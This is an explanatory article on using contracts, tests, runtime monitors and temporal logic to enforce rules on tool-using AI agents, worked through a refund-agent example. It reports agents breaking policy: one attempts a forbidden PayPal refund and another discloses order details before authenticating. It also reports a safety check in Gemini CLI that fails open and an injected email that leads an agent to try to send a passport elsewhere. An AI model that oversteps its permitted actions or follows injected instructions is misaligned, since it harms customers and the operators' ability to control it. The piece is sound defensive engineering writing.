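# Software invariants for AI agents: what contracts, tests, runtime monitors and database constraints can check

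## What is an invariant, and what can be observed of an AI agent?

In software engineering, an invariant is a condition that stays true however a program runs. For example, the balance of an ordinary bank account should never fall below zero, and a booking system should never sell one seat twice. Engineers write such conditions down and check them with contracts on single procedures, automatically generated tests, monitors that follow a program while it runs, and constraints inside a database. They developed these tools for programs that people write line by line. Companies now give some of the same work, such as issuing refunds or changing orders, to AI agents, in which a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) chooses the operations. The operations and most of the conditions on them have hardly changed, but the component that chooses the operations is very different,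 so the older tools work well for some conditions and badly for others.

### States, predicates and invariants

A simple bank account program has one variable, the balance b, which starts at 100, and two operations, each of which takes a positive amount n. Deposit adds n to b. Withdraw subtracts n from b if n is at most b, and otherwise does nothing. A state is an assignment of values to the program's variables, so b = 100 and b = 30 are different states. A predicate on states is a condition that is either true or false in each state. For example, b ≥ 0 is true when b is 30 and false when b is −5. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Leslie Lamport (2024) defines an invariant as a formula that is true in every state of every possible execution.

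Nobody can test every execution, because customers may deposit and withdraw in any order for as long as they like. The standard argument instead has two steps. First, the condition holds at the start, because 100 ≥ 0. Second, if the condition holds before an operation, it also holds afterward. A deposit raises b, and a withdrawal goes through only when n ≤ b, so b − n is at least zero. No sequence of operations can therefore push the balance below zero. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, call the two steps initiation and consecution. They state them for loops and note that invariants on objects, such as this account, have nearly the same form.

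A condition can be a true invariant and still fail the second step. Suppose the bank adds card payments in two stages, with a second variable h for money on hold, which starts at 0. Hold adds n to h if h + n ≤ b. Settle subtracts h from b and sets h back to 0. Withdraw now requires n ≤ b − h. The balance still never falls below zero, but b ≥ 0 is no longer enough to prove it. If b = 10 and h = 50, Settle changes b to −40. The program never reaches that state, but proving this requires the stronger condition 0 ≤ h ≤ b, which every operation preserves. Lamport calls such a condition inductive, and holds that a program acts correctly at each point because its current state satisfies one.

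Other requirements concern the order of events. We can't tell from b whether a customer showed a card before withdrawing money. To check that, we need the trace, the ordered record of what happened in one run. Lamport (1993), in *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, separated functional systems, which turn an input into an output, from reactive systems, which keep interacting with their surroundings and can be described only by the set of sequences of states they may go through. An agent in conversation with a customer is reactive. A program can, however, record its history in its state. If we add a variable that is false at first and becomes true once the customer shows a card, the requirement is again a predicate on single states. The same method works for every safety property, meaning any requirement whose violation can no longer be undone after some point in the run.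 For this reason, "invariant" covers conditions on whole runs as well as on states.

An invariant alone is rarely enough to establish that a program is correct. For example, a bank that refused every withdrawal would always keep b ≥ 0. Judging correctness also requires a specification, which Lamport describes as "an abstract statement of what it means for a system to be correct". The specification has to be independent of the program for a comparison of the two to be meaningful. Furia and colleagues use Euclid's algorithm as their first example. Its specification is that the result is the greatest common divisor of the two input numbers. The program repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until they are equal, so 12 and 18 become 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. Both numbers change, but their greatest common divisor stays at 6, and this invariant connects the program to the specification.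 Subtraction is not part of the specification, so the same specification could be used to check a program that worked by division.

### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it changes nothing outside itself. To make an agent, developers surround it with an ordinary program, the runtime, and with tools, which are functions that look up or change data. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, break the resulting loop into five steps:

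1. *Infer.* The runtime gives the model the whole text so far, including the operator's instructions and the customer's messages, and the model produces more text.
2. *Invoke.* If that text contains a passage in an agreed format, with the name of a tool and values for its arguments, the runtime parses it as a tool call and adds the call to the running text.
3. *Execute.* The tool runs, and may change stored data.
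4. *Feedback.* The runtime adds the tool's output to the running text, and the model starts again from the longer text.
5. *Terminate.* If the model's text contains no tool call, it goes to the customer as a message.

In customer service, the customer's reply then starts another round. Of the five steps, only execution changes the data behind the tools. The natural place for a preventive check is therefore just before execution, when the call exists as structured data but has had no effect yet.

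### What leaves a record

Most of what an agent does in this loop is easy to log. In the formal model of Kamath and colleagues, a trace is a list of events. Each event contains the tool's name, its arguments, its output, and selected facts about the stored data just before the call. The tools' developers supply these facts through small read-only functions. One such function compares the payment method in a proposed refund with the method on the order's record. Logged calls and outputs are not always enough to make this comparison, because the agent may never have looked up the method on record. Messages to the customer are also logged as text.

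A runtime rule can check an agent's action without observing what the model represents or intends. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) includes an internal state in its definition of an agent. The model builds this state from what it observes, and the next action depends on the state and the user's instruction. But the rule in the paper's motivating example doesn't use the internal state. A user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son, and there may one day be another Bob, such as a friend or a new employee. Just before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. This check needs only the recipient of the planned transfer, not which Bob the model "had in mind", if that phrase applies to a model. The sample predicates for other domains don't use the internal state either. They test whether a command is destructive,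 whether an object is fragile, or whether an obstacle is within a given distance.

A developer who holds a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can record every intermediate value the network computes, but there is no agreed way to translate those values into a statement such as "the model takes this to be the original card". A company that rents a model from a commercial provider can observe less. Kamath and colleagues had to build a coarser version of their method for such models because the providers do not expose the full list of probabilities for the next token (a short piece of text). Some models also write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning is useful evidence, but it is also an output, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it is an accurate account of what led to the call.

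### Why a learned component is different

The proof about the bank account relied on a line in the withdrawal code that compared n with b. A language model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of weights, which training adjusts until the outputs score well on examples and feedback. The program that runs the network has source code, but that code contains nothing about refunds.

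The operator's instructions mention refunds, but they are input to the model, which can fail to follow them. In one of the tests by Kamath and colleagues, a scripted customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted it although its instructions prohibited this. Without any safeguard, agents on that model scored 77.4% for conformance to the tool-use policies, and agents on GPT-5 scored 83.7%. Both models date from 2025 and have stronger successors, so these figures are out of date. But a better score would still be measured on a sample of conversations, whereas the argument about withdrawals covered every case.

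Behaviour also varies from run to run. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the runtime usually draws from these at random, so the same conversation can lead to different calls. Operating systems have long faced a similar problem, because they must coordinate components whose relative speeds nobody controls. For such cases, *Invariance and Non-Determinacy* recommends proving that no single action can falsify the invariant, so that the order of the actions no longer matters. Likewise, an engineer who can show that none of an agent's available tools can break a condition, whatever the arguments, does not need to predict what the model will do. The bank account is an example, since the withdrawal code makes the comparison whoever asks for the money. This method works only for conditions on what the tools change, so it does not cover what the model tells people or why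 it chooses one call over another.

Much of what a model does also has no specification like Euclid's one line to compare it with. Developers train models on examples partly because nobody knows how to write down exactly what, for example, makes a good reply to an upset customer.

### The refund agent and its six rules

The benchmark tau-bench illustrates these differences. In it, agents serve simulated customers by using tools and following a written policy. *CAST* (2026) describes its retail part as having 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change data. The 115 retail tasks include returns, exchanges, cancellations and changes of address. According to *Counsel* (2026), the benchmark grades a run by checking whether the final database matches a known goal and whether the agent gave the customer required information, such as a price. Setting the goals proved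 difficult. *SABER* (2025) reports that retail tasks often left out needed details, for instance by telling the simulated customer to pay "with the credit card" when several cards were on file, and offers a corrected version of the benchmark.

The refund agent is a simplified relative of the agents in that benchmark. It can identify a customer, look up an order, issue a refund and send a confirmation. Each order's record holds the customer who placed it, the amount paid, the payment method and any refunds so far. Six rules apply, in the form in which a shop manager might give them, before anyone has made them exact:

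1. Authenticate the customer before looking up an order.
2. Refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.
3. Refunds on an order never total more than was paid.
4. A confirmation eventually follows every refund.
5. The decision does not depend on the customer's name or phrasing.
6. The agent does not mislead the customer.

The first two follow the benchmark's own retail policy closely. The other four are additions that most shops would recognise.

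Rule 1 is about the sequence of actions. Kamath and colleagues describe a test in which a simulated customer, Sofia Li, wants to return a digital camera and gives an order number. The agent, running with a guardrail that uses a second language model as judge, looked up the order and disclosed its details without first checking who she was. The same lookup would have been proper two steps later. Because it changed no records, comparing the final databases could not reveal the fault. Their exact version of "authenticate" requires that an earlier identity check succeeded, that the order exists, and that the person identified is the one who placed it. Without the last condition, a caller could identify herself truthfully and then read a stranger's order.

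Rule 2 can be checked from a single call and the order's record. The request for a PayPal refund breaks the rule regardless of what happens before or after it. Even so, an exact version of the rule can differ from what people meant. Kamath and colleagues accept a refund if the payment method matches the record or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". By itself, that condition is looser than the rule, which allows a refund to a gift card only if the customer already has the card.

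Rule 3 is about stored data. Suppose a customer paid $80, got $50 back on Monday and asks for another $50 on Tuesday, perhaps from a different copy of the agent. Each refund is below $80, and both conversations may look normal. Only the running total shows that the two refunds together exceed the payment. The rule has the same form as the bank balance rule, with the amount paid minus the amount refunded in place of b. If the shop records refunds as pending before paying them, the condition must count the pending ones too, just as the bank had to count money on hold.

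Rule 4 requires the agent to send a confirmation after it issues a refund, but the manager's wording sets no deadline. If the agent issues a refund at 10:02 and has sent no confirmation by 10:05, or even by 10:30, it has not yet broken the rule, because it could still send one.

Checking rule 5 requires comparing several runs. A log in which the agent refuses Mia Garcia a refund may contain no errors, but it would still be evidence of a violation if the agent had granted the same request, on the same facts, to a customer with another name. The classical theory does not quite cover this case, because a correctness property, as Lamport recounts its definition, is true or false of an individual execution. Researchers have begun to vary the customer deliberately. For example, tau-trait, an extension of the benchmark that *CAST* also uses, simulates customers with different personas to test robustness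 and fairness, and 120 of its 218 tasks are in retail.

Rule 6 is about meaning. Some breaches would be obvious, such as when the agent announces a refund although the refund tool returned an error. Others contain no false statement. For example, an agent might write "I can put the money on a gift card for you today" without mentioning that it could also refund the customer's credit card, which she would have preferred. The log contains the whole message, but whether it misleads her depends on how she will interpret it and what she already knows, which the log doesn't record.

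## What can preconditions, postconditions and assertions guarantee about a call to a model?

The withdrawal code in the bank account example compared the amount n with the balance b before subtracting. A programmer could also leave that comparison to whoever calls the operation, and write down what the caller has to ensure. Tony Hoare's program logic of 1969 gave engineers a way to state this exactly. In its usual modern notation, {P} C {Q} means that if the predicate P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then the predicate Q is true afterward. P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. For a withdrawal that makes no comparison of its own, the triple is

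{n ≤ b} b := b − n {b ≥ 0}

where the middle part stores the value b − n as the new balance.

To prove the triple, we replace b in the postcondition with its new value, b − n. This gives b − n ≥ 0, or equivalently n ≤ b. So n ≤ b is the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand to guarantee b ≥ 0 afterward. A stricter condition, such as n ≤ b − 10, would also be enough. The triple guarantees nothing if n > b or if the command never finishes.

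### Obligations and blame

Bertrand Meyer based a method for building software on such triples and called it design by contract. The precondition and postcondition form a contract between an operation and its callers, and each condition obliges one side and benefits the other.

| | Obligation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Ask for no more than the balance | The balance falls by exactly n |
| Withdrawal | Reduce the balance by exactly n | No need to handle requests above the balance |

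The contract also determines which code is at fault when something fails. If n > b at the call, the mistake is in the caller's code, even if the program crashes inside the withdrawal. If n ≤ b at the call and the balance still comes out wrong, the mistake is in the withdrawal code.

Some conditions apply to a piece of data rather than to a single operation. In Meyer's method, a class invariant is a condition that holds once an object is created and after every operation on it. For an order in the shop, rule 3 becomes the class invariant refunded ≤ paid. Every operation on the order can rely on this condition at the start and must ensure it holds at the end, but may break it briefly in between. If two copies of the agent can work on one order at the same time, the database must prevent one copy from reading the order while the other has temporarily broken the condition.

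The contract also limits how one component may replace another. A replacement may weaken the precondition and strengthen the postcondition, but not the reverse, because existing callers ensure only the old precondition and rely on the old postcondition. For example, suppose the shop's refund service accepts orders up to a year old and pays within three days. A new service that accepts older orders and pays within one day can take its place without any change to the callers. A new service that requires a manager's code can't, because the existing callers don't send one. (Some runtime monitors use assume-guarantee contracts, which extend these ideas from single calls to whole traces.)

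Programmers often write assertions instead of proving their contracts. An assertion checks the precondition or postcondition while the program runs and signals an error if it is false. It covers only the current run, but it needs no mathematics and catches the mistake close to its source. Many teams switch assertions off in released software to save time, on the grounds that testing has given them enough confidence in the code.

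### A precondition for the refund tool

Rule 2 allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. As a contract on the refund tool, it looks like this:

```
refund(order, amount, method)
  requires  method = order.payment_method
            or method is in order.customer.gift_cards
  ensures   order.refunded = old(order.refunded) + amount
```

The second line of the requirement looks up the gift cards in the customer's record, so a model cannot satisfy it by making up an identifier that contains "gift_card".

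Under design by contract, the caller must make sure the precondition is true. Here the caller is a runtime that passes on whatever the model produced. Blaming the model for a refund to a stranger's PayPal account wouldn't recover the money. Meyer warned against using preconditions to check input from outside the software, such as what a person types, because nobody can bind a person to a contract. A model's tool call is more like typed input than like a call from reviewed code. The refund tool itself should therefore check the condition. Its precondition then becomes "true", since it accepts any call, and its postcondition becomes "either the money went to a permitted method, or nothing changed and the tool returned an error".

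This is one of several ways to impose the rule. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, rank constraints on a model by who or what can break them:

- *Prompt-only.* The program states the constraint to the model and never verifies it. The agent in the PayPal test had rule 2 in its instructions and attempted the refund anyway.
- *Code-checked.* The program tests the constraint and rejects or repairs a value that violates it. The refund tool does this when it evaluates the requirement above, and only a bug in the check can let a bad call through.
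- *Capability-bound.* The model has no means of violating the constraint.

To reach the third level, the shop could remove the payment method from the tool's arguments. One tool would take an order and an amount and look up the original payment method. Another would take a position in the customer's list of gift cards and reject positions that don't exist. The model would then have no way to specify a refund to PayPal. Weng and colleagues hold that a capability-bound constraint doesn't fail at all, though this assumes that the tool's code looks up the right record.

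### What a check on the reply proves

An engineer can prove the refund tool's postcondition by reading its code, as we did for the withdrawal, but can't do the same for the model that chooses the refund, because the model has no such code to read. Weng and colleagues replace C in the triple with a model call and conclude that the call's postcondition holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

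A program with such a check asks the model for a reply and stops with an error if Q is false of that reply. If the program continues, Q is true. This proof uses no facts about the model, so it applies equally to a weak model, a strong one and one that an attacker has taken over. Unlike an ordinary assertion, the check must stay on after release, because no amount of testing makes it redundant.

The proof has two limits. First, a program must be able to evaluate Q. A program can easily test whether the reply names one of the tools on offer, but not whether the reply misleads the customer. Second, the check does not guarantee that the agent gets anything done. If the model returned nonsense every time, every reply would fail the check and the customer would never get a refund.

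### What 40 agent systems check

Weng and colleagues examined how often developers write the checks that their programs need. They studied 496 call sites (places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply) in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI. Of 917 separate outputs, 48% either determined which operations ran next or ran as code themselves, and 73% of those went only to the program or to other models, without anyone seeing them.

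Reading the code shows which checks exist but not which are missing, so the researchers used four language-model agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, to reconstruct an expected contract and an actual one for each call. The first agent read the code and described what the call had to achieve, without copying the existing checks. The second received only this description and derived the expected contract. It included a constraint only if it could give a concrete failure that would happen without it and the constraint ruled out no legitimate reply. The third received only the code and listed the constraints that the program imposed, and the fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed every step, in full or on a sample, making 17,428 judgments.

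At 82% of the call sites, the code made checks both before and after the call. Yet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints were unmet, and only 26 of the 492 sites with judged constraints, or 5.3%, satisfied their whole contract. The 63% is more informative than the 5.3%, because few sites will satisfy a whole contract when each constraint is often unmet. If a program meets each constraint with a probability of 37%, independently of the others, it will meet all four constraints at a site about 2% of the time. Most of the unmet constraints, 39% of all those expected, were checked only for some values, conditions or paths. Another 15% of the expected constraints had no counterpart in the code.

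Postconditions had the most gaps, at 72%, because programs mostly checked the form of a reply, such as whether it parsed, and less often whether its content was acceptable. STORM, a system that writes research articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests exactly "Yes." or "No." Its code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it accepts the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer. Gemini CLI has an optional safeguard that asks a model whether a planned tool call complies with a security policy. The code allows the call if the reply is empty or doesn't parse, or if the request fails. A refund agent that handled errors this way would issue a refund whenever its identity check crashed.

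Developers also put a capability boundary, the strongest level of protection, on only 25% of the constraints for which the expected contract required one. They left 268 constraints, such as a limit on the length of a list, to the prompt alone, which is the weakest level, although simple code could have checked them. In 18 of the 23 systems where the researchers could make the comparison, call sites whose outputs steer the program were no better protected than other call sites.

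The researchers found 1,697 gaps and excluded 1,407 as harmless, for example because a later check caught the bad value. In 114 of the remaining 290, the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed the path from a bad reply to a harmful effect. These 114 gaps came from 60 distinct mechanisms. In tests, 38 of the 60 triggered, 36 with a real model supplying the bad value and two without any model call. Some needed no attacker. For example, the assistant JARVIS picked a tool outside its list of candidates in all five runs because the model invented identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue.

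For each of the 38 mechanisms, the researchers wrote the smallest patch that enforced the missing constraint, and the original attack or error then failed every time. But a variant of the attack still succeeded in three cases, and the patches completely closed only 23 of the 38. Some of the other 15 needed a judgment about meaning that can't be reduced to a fixed pattern, and others needed a stronger sandbox or other infrastructure.

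The study's expected contracts are judgments about what a call needs, and other analysts might include somewhat different constraints. The trigger tests used a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, with up to ten phrasings of each attack, so they show that a weakness can occur but not how often. Companies' closed systems may be better or worse. These limits don't affect the main finding much, because the examples are visible in public code. We can learn little about whether checks are the right ones by counting them.

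### Replacing one model with another

Developers replace models often, and the replacement rule from design by contract applies only partly. It works well for inputs. A new model that accepts the same tool descriptions and longer conversations has a weaker precondition, so the old program can keep using it. If the new model requires a different format, the old program no longer meets its precondition and has to change.

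Outputs are harder to compare, because neither model has a proven postcondition. A higher average score does not imply a stronger postcondition. Even if the old model followed rule 2 in 97% of test conversations and the new one does so in 99%, the new model may fail on a kind of request that the old one always handled correctly, and a program that relied on the old behaviour would break.

Of the 22 mechanisms that never triggered in the call-site study, 15 stayed inactive because the model, or a safety filter at the service that hosts it, declined to produce the harmful value. Weng and colleagues point out that these refusals may disappear when the developer changes the model, even if the program stays the same, while the constraints in code remain.

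It is therefore safer to attach the contract to the model together with its checks. The checks then guarantee the same postcondition for any model, and the developer can compare models by how often they pass. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) similarly treats agents that satisfy the same contracts as equivalent with respect to those contracts, differing only in their probability of success, their cost and how complex a contract they could satisfy. This equivalence covers only what the contracts specify. Two refund agents could both satisfy rule 2 on every call while one was rude to customers, because rule 2 doesn't cover politeness.

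### Retries and independence

The contract layer that Leoveanu-Condrei built checks the input before each model call and the output after it. If a check fails, the layer prompts the model to correct its answer, up to a set number of attempts. Each new prompt includes the latest error message and those from earlier attempts, so that the model doesn't keep returning to the same errors. If 90% of attempts pass and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will pass 99.9% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, since a model that has misread an order once may well misread it again.

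After the last failed attempt, the layer returns either a safe default or the model's raw output, depending on how the developer configured it. The aim is that a failed contract never stops the system from operating. Returning the raw output may be fine for an article summary, but for refunds it would repeat the mistake in Gemini CLI. The refund agent should therefore use the default, which should be no refund.

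A model that usually satisfies a contract on a single call may still violate it at some point in a long conversation. If each call has a 99% chance of complying, and the calls are independent, the chance that all 50 calls in a conversation comply is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. About two in five such conversations would then contain at least one violation.

The calls are probably not independent, however. The same weights produce every call, and the runtime feeds earlier calls and their results back to the model, so one mistake can lead to the next. A confusing customer also stays confusing for the whole conversation. Failures are therefore likely to cluster. In the extreme case, the agent fails on every call in one conversation out of 100 and on none in the other 99. Each call still has a compliance rate of 99%, but 99% of conversations are free of violations. At the opposite extreme, no conversation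 has more than one violation, and half of all conversations have exactly one. The share of conversations without violations therefore lies between 50% and 99%, however the calls depend on each other, and the 60% calculated by assuming independence is near the pessimistic end.

This range assumes that 99% is the right rate for these conversations. That may be much too high for a customer who is trying to cheat the shop, because such a customer can look for phrasing on which the model fails. An average over ordinary customers is weak evidence of how often the model would fail then.

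### Contracts that allow for chance

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, puts probability into the definition of a contract. He divides constraints into hard ones, which the agent must never violate, and soft ones, which it may violate briefly if it recovers. For the refund agent, rule 2 would be hard and a professional tone would be soft. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over a session if, given that the preconditions held at the start, two statements are true:

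- With probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that hold falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, for example, at least 95% of sessions must have no hard violation. In at least 95% of sessions, whenever the agent breaks more than a tenth of its soft constraints, it must be back within that limit three steps later. The claim must also include the session length, since an agent that achieves p = 0.95 over ten steps may not do so over 100.

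In Bhardwaj's example of how recovery helps, each step complies with a probability of 99%, independently, so 100 steps all comply about 37% of the time. If the system also repairs 95% of violations, the probability that none goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%. Recovery cuts the rate of unrepaired violations from 1% to 0.05% per step, so the probability still decays exponentially but takes 20 times as long, falling to about 37% after 2,000 steps. Bhardwaj describes this as replacing exponential decay with linear decay, but the linear formula is only a lower bound. The 95% also includes sessions with violations that the system later repaired. Counting those sessions as compliant is reasonable if the violation was a lapse in tone, but much less so if money went to the wrong account.

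Bhardwaj extends the same reasoning to agents that work in sequence. If each of five agents satisfies its contract 95% of the time and each of the four handoffs succeeds 98% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 71% of the time. He cautions that agents built on the same model may fail together. If the individual rates stay the same, the chain then succeeds more often than multiplying the rates predicts, because failures that coincide leave more runs with no failure at all, as in the example of the 50 calls. Bhardwaj says that multiplying would be too optimistic in this case, but it is too optimistic only when success at one stage makes failure at another more likely.

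The paper's main theorem is about drift, the gradual departure of an agent from its specification during a long session. The drift score D runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of constraints that the agent violates with a measure of how far its recent mix of actions differs from a reference mix. Bhardwaj assumes that D follows a standard random process:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which drift builds up, γ is the strength of the contract's correction, and the last term is random noise. On average, D stops changing when α = γD, so it settles around α/γ. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2, for instance, the average would be 0.1. This result follows from the equation by standard mathematics, but it's an open question whether agents behave as the equation assumes. The theorem's condition that γ be greater than α doesn't help much, because it only ensures that the average is below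 1, and the score can't exceed 1 anyway.

The tests give the equation mixed support at best. In 12-turn sessions with four models, GPT-5.2's drift stayed at about 0.083 through turn 8 and then rose to 0.169 by turn 12. The other models showed a similar pattern. The equation does not predict a flat stretch followed by a rise, because in the assumed process the average approaches its final level more and more slowly. Bhardwaj nevertheless takes the result as confirmation, since the score stayed below his alert threshold. Twelve turns are too few to tell whether the rise would have stopped, and there was no comparison group because sessions without a contract received no drift score.

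In shorter sessions with seven models, agents under contract had between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session, while agents without one had between 0 and 0.3. The paper attributes this difference to contracts revealing violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. However, the same evaluator also checked the recorded sessions of the agents without a contract, and it should have found any such violations. Either the contract made the agents behave worse on these measures, or the two evaluations did not measure the same thing. The contract raised average compliance with hard constraints only from 96.1% to 97.3%, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the seven models.

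Bhardwaj is the sole author of the method, the software that enforces it and the benchmark that tests it, and he has a patent pending. This is a reason to wait for an independent test before relying on the results. The definition of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction is useful regardless of these results, because it requires a developer to state how often, how badly and for how long an agent may fall short.

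### Proof before each action

Another approach keeps the certainty of classical contracts by applying proof to the action instead of the model. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi describe a system in which an agent must prove that a tool call is safe before the call can run. The parties first model everything each tool might do and write clauses that must hold at every instant. The agent then attaches a proof, written in a formal language, to each call it proposes. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. If it isn't, the agent receives an error message and can try again.

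Suppose the clause is rule 3, refunded ≤ paid, and the record shows that the customer paid $80 and has received $50 in refunds. If the agent proposes a refund of $30, it must prove that 50 + 30 ≤ 80, which is easy. If it proposes $50, it would have to prove that 100 ≤ 80, which is false, so no valid proof exists. The proof must cover everything the tool might do, in every state that the agent can't rule out from what it sees. For instance, if the tool might add $1 for postage, the $30 refund fails too. The agent has to prove the weakest precondition of the call, the same idea that gave n ≤ b for the withdrawal.

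Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the clauses hold throughout the run for any agent. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip and a visa for a family. The Airlock holds the passport. The agent can only ask the Airlock to send it, and the consulate is the only permitted recipient. The agent reads an email with instructions to send the passport to another address and tries to follow them. The Airlock blocks the call because there is no proof that the address is permitted, so it doesn't need to recognise the email as an attack.

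For a rule as simple as rule 2, a proof offers little that an ordinary check in the refund tool doesn't, since both involve a single comparison. Proofs become useful when no quick program can decide whether an action is safe, because the trusted program can easily check a proof that was hard for the agent to find.

The assumptions are demanding, though none is about the agent's intentions. The proof checker must be sound, and the Airlock must run as specified. The model of each tool must cover every state that can arise during a call, including those caused by other people or systems. The records must also be accurate. If the order record shows $50 but the payment company has sent $60, a correct proof about the record can still lead to an excessive refund. The agent must have no other way to act, because a proof gives no protection if the agent can contact the payment company directly.

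The clauses must also express what the parties want. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. Every action could satisfy this contract even if mismatched dates made the trip useless. Some conditions can't be written as a formula, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties may appoint an expert, which can be a language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. If rule 6 were checked this way, the agent could prove that the expert had approved a message, but not that the message wasn't misleading.

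The researchers have checked their theorems by computer but leave practical evaluation to future work. It is not yet known how often agents could find the required proofs in time, or how much computation the search would take. An agent that fails to find a proof can't make the call, so a customer entitled to a refund might not receive it.

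## Which rules about the order of actions can a monitor decide while the agent runs?

A contract on the refund tool applies to one call at a time, but rules 1 and 4 concern several calls. Rule 1 requires the agent to authenticate the customer before it looks up an order, and rule 4 requires that a confirmation eventually follow every refund. To check these rules, engineers use a monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports after each action whether the run has violated a rule. The monitor needs an exact statement of each rule, which engineers usually write in temporal logic.

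### Rules 1 and 4 as formulas

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977 as a way to reason about programs. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→). Formulas start from predicates that are true or false at each step of a trace. For the refund agent, a step is one action, and four predicates are enough for now: auth (the agent checked the customer's identity and the check succeeded), lookup, refund and confirm. The operators connect one step to later ones:

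| Operator | Name | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | there is a next step, and φ is true there |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ is true at this step or some later one |
| □φ | always | φ is true at this step and every later one |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at this step or some later one, and φ is true at every step before that |

Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end, which suits an operating system, but customer-service sessions and most business processes do end. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses LTLf, a version of the logic for finite traces. The operators look the same, but a finite trace has a last step, where ○φ is false whatever φ is.

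Rule 1 becomes

(¬lookup U auth) ∨ □¬lookup

In words, the agent does no lookup until the customer is authenticated, or it does no lookup at all. The second option is necessary because "until" requires authentication to happen eventually. Without that option, the agent would break the rule whenever a customer asked about opening hours and left without authenticating.

Rule 4 becomes

□(refund → ◇confirm)

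In words, whenever the agent issues a refund, a confirmation eventually follows. The formula is true even if the agent issues three refunds and then sends only one confirmation, because that confirmation comes after all three. A shop that wants a separate confirmation for each refund has to attach the refund's number x to both predicates and require refund(x) → ◇confirm(x) for every x. Rule 1 needs a similar change to ensure that the customer who passed the identity check is the one who placed the order. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that use third-party skills (packages of instructions, scripts and tools). Its policy language has a built-in way to link actions on the same object, so a rule can require the agent to validate a particular file before using that same file.

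### Running rule 1 as an automaton

A standard algorithm turns any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with a table that gives the next state for each action. The automaton for rule 1 needs three states. It begins in Start and moves to Cleared if authentication comes first, or to Broken if a lookup comes first.

| Current state | After auth | After lookup | After any other action |
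|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Cleared | Broken | Start |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

A run satisfies rule 1 if it ends in Start or Cleared. The two runs below contain the same four actions, with the second and third in a different order:

| Step | Run A | State | Run B | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | greeting | Start | greeting | Start |
| 2 | auth | Cleared | lookup | Broken |
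| 3 | lookup | Cleared | auth | Broken |
| 4 | refund | Cleared | refund | Broken |

In run B the agent authenticates the customer one step after opening the order. No later action can undo that violation, so the automaton stays in the Broken state.

To prevent the violation, the monitor has to check each proposed call against the automaton before the tool runs. In run B, the lookup at step 2 would lead to Broken, so the monitor rejects it, and the automaton stays in Start because the lookup never ran. The agent can then authenticate the customer and ask for the lookup again. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system that works this way. When the system rejects a call, it sends the model a short message with the rule involved and, where possible, the action that should come first.

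The monitor stores only the current state, so checking an action takes no more work in a long conversation than in a short one. The automaton can be large, because its number of states may grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Xiao and colleagues avoid building it in full. Their monitor keeps a formula for what the rest of the run must satisfy and rewrites it after each action. For rule 4, it starts with □(refund → ◇confirm). After a refund, the remaining formula is ◇confirm ∧ □(refund → ◇confirm), and after a confirmation it is the original one again. If the formula simplifies to "false", the violation is permanent. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may detect a violation later than it could, because the simplifier can miss that a remaining formula, such as ◇confirm ∧ □¬confirm, is impossible to satisfy.

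### Four verdicts

A formula is either true or false of a finished trace, but a monitor needs more than these two values while the agent is still running. If the agent issues a refund at 10:02 and sends the confirmation at 10:04, rule 4 is false of the trace at 10:03 and becomes true a minute later. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) restates two maxims for verdicts on unfinished runs. Impartiality requires that a monitor never give a final verdict that a continuation could overturn. Anticipation requires that it give the final verdict as soon as no continuation could change it. Plain true-or-false evaluation of the trace so far does not meet these maxims.

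The standard remedy is to use four verdicts, which De Giacomo and colleagues define for finite traces as follows:

- *Permanently satisfied.* The trace so far satisfies the rule, and so does every continuation.
- *Permanently violated.* The trace so far violates the rule, and so does every continuation.
- *Currently satisfied.* The trace so far satisfies the rule, but some continuation violates it.
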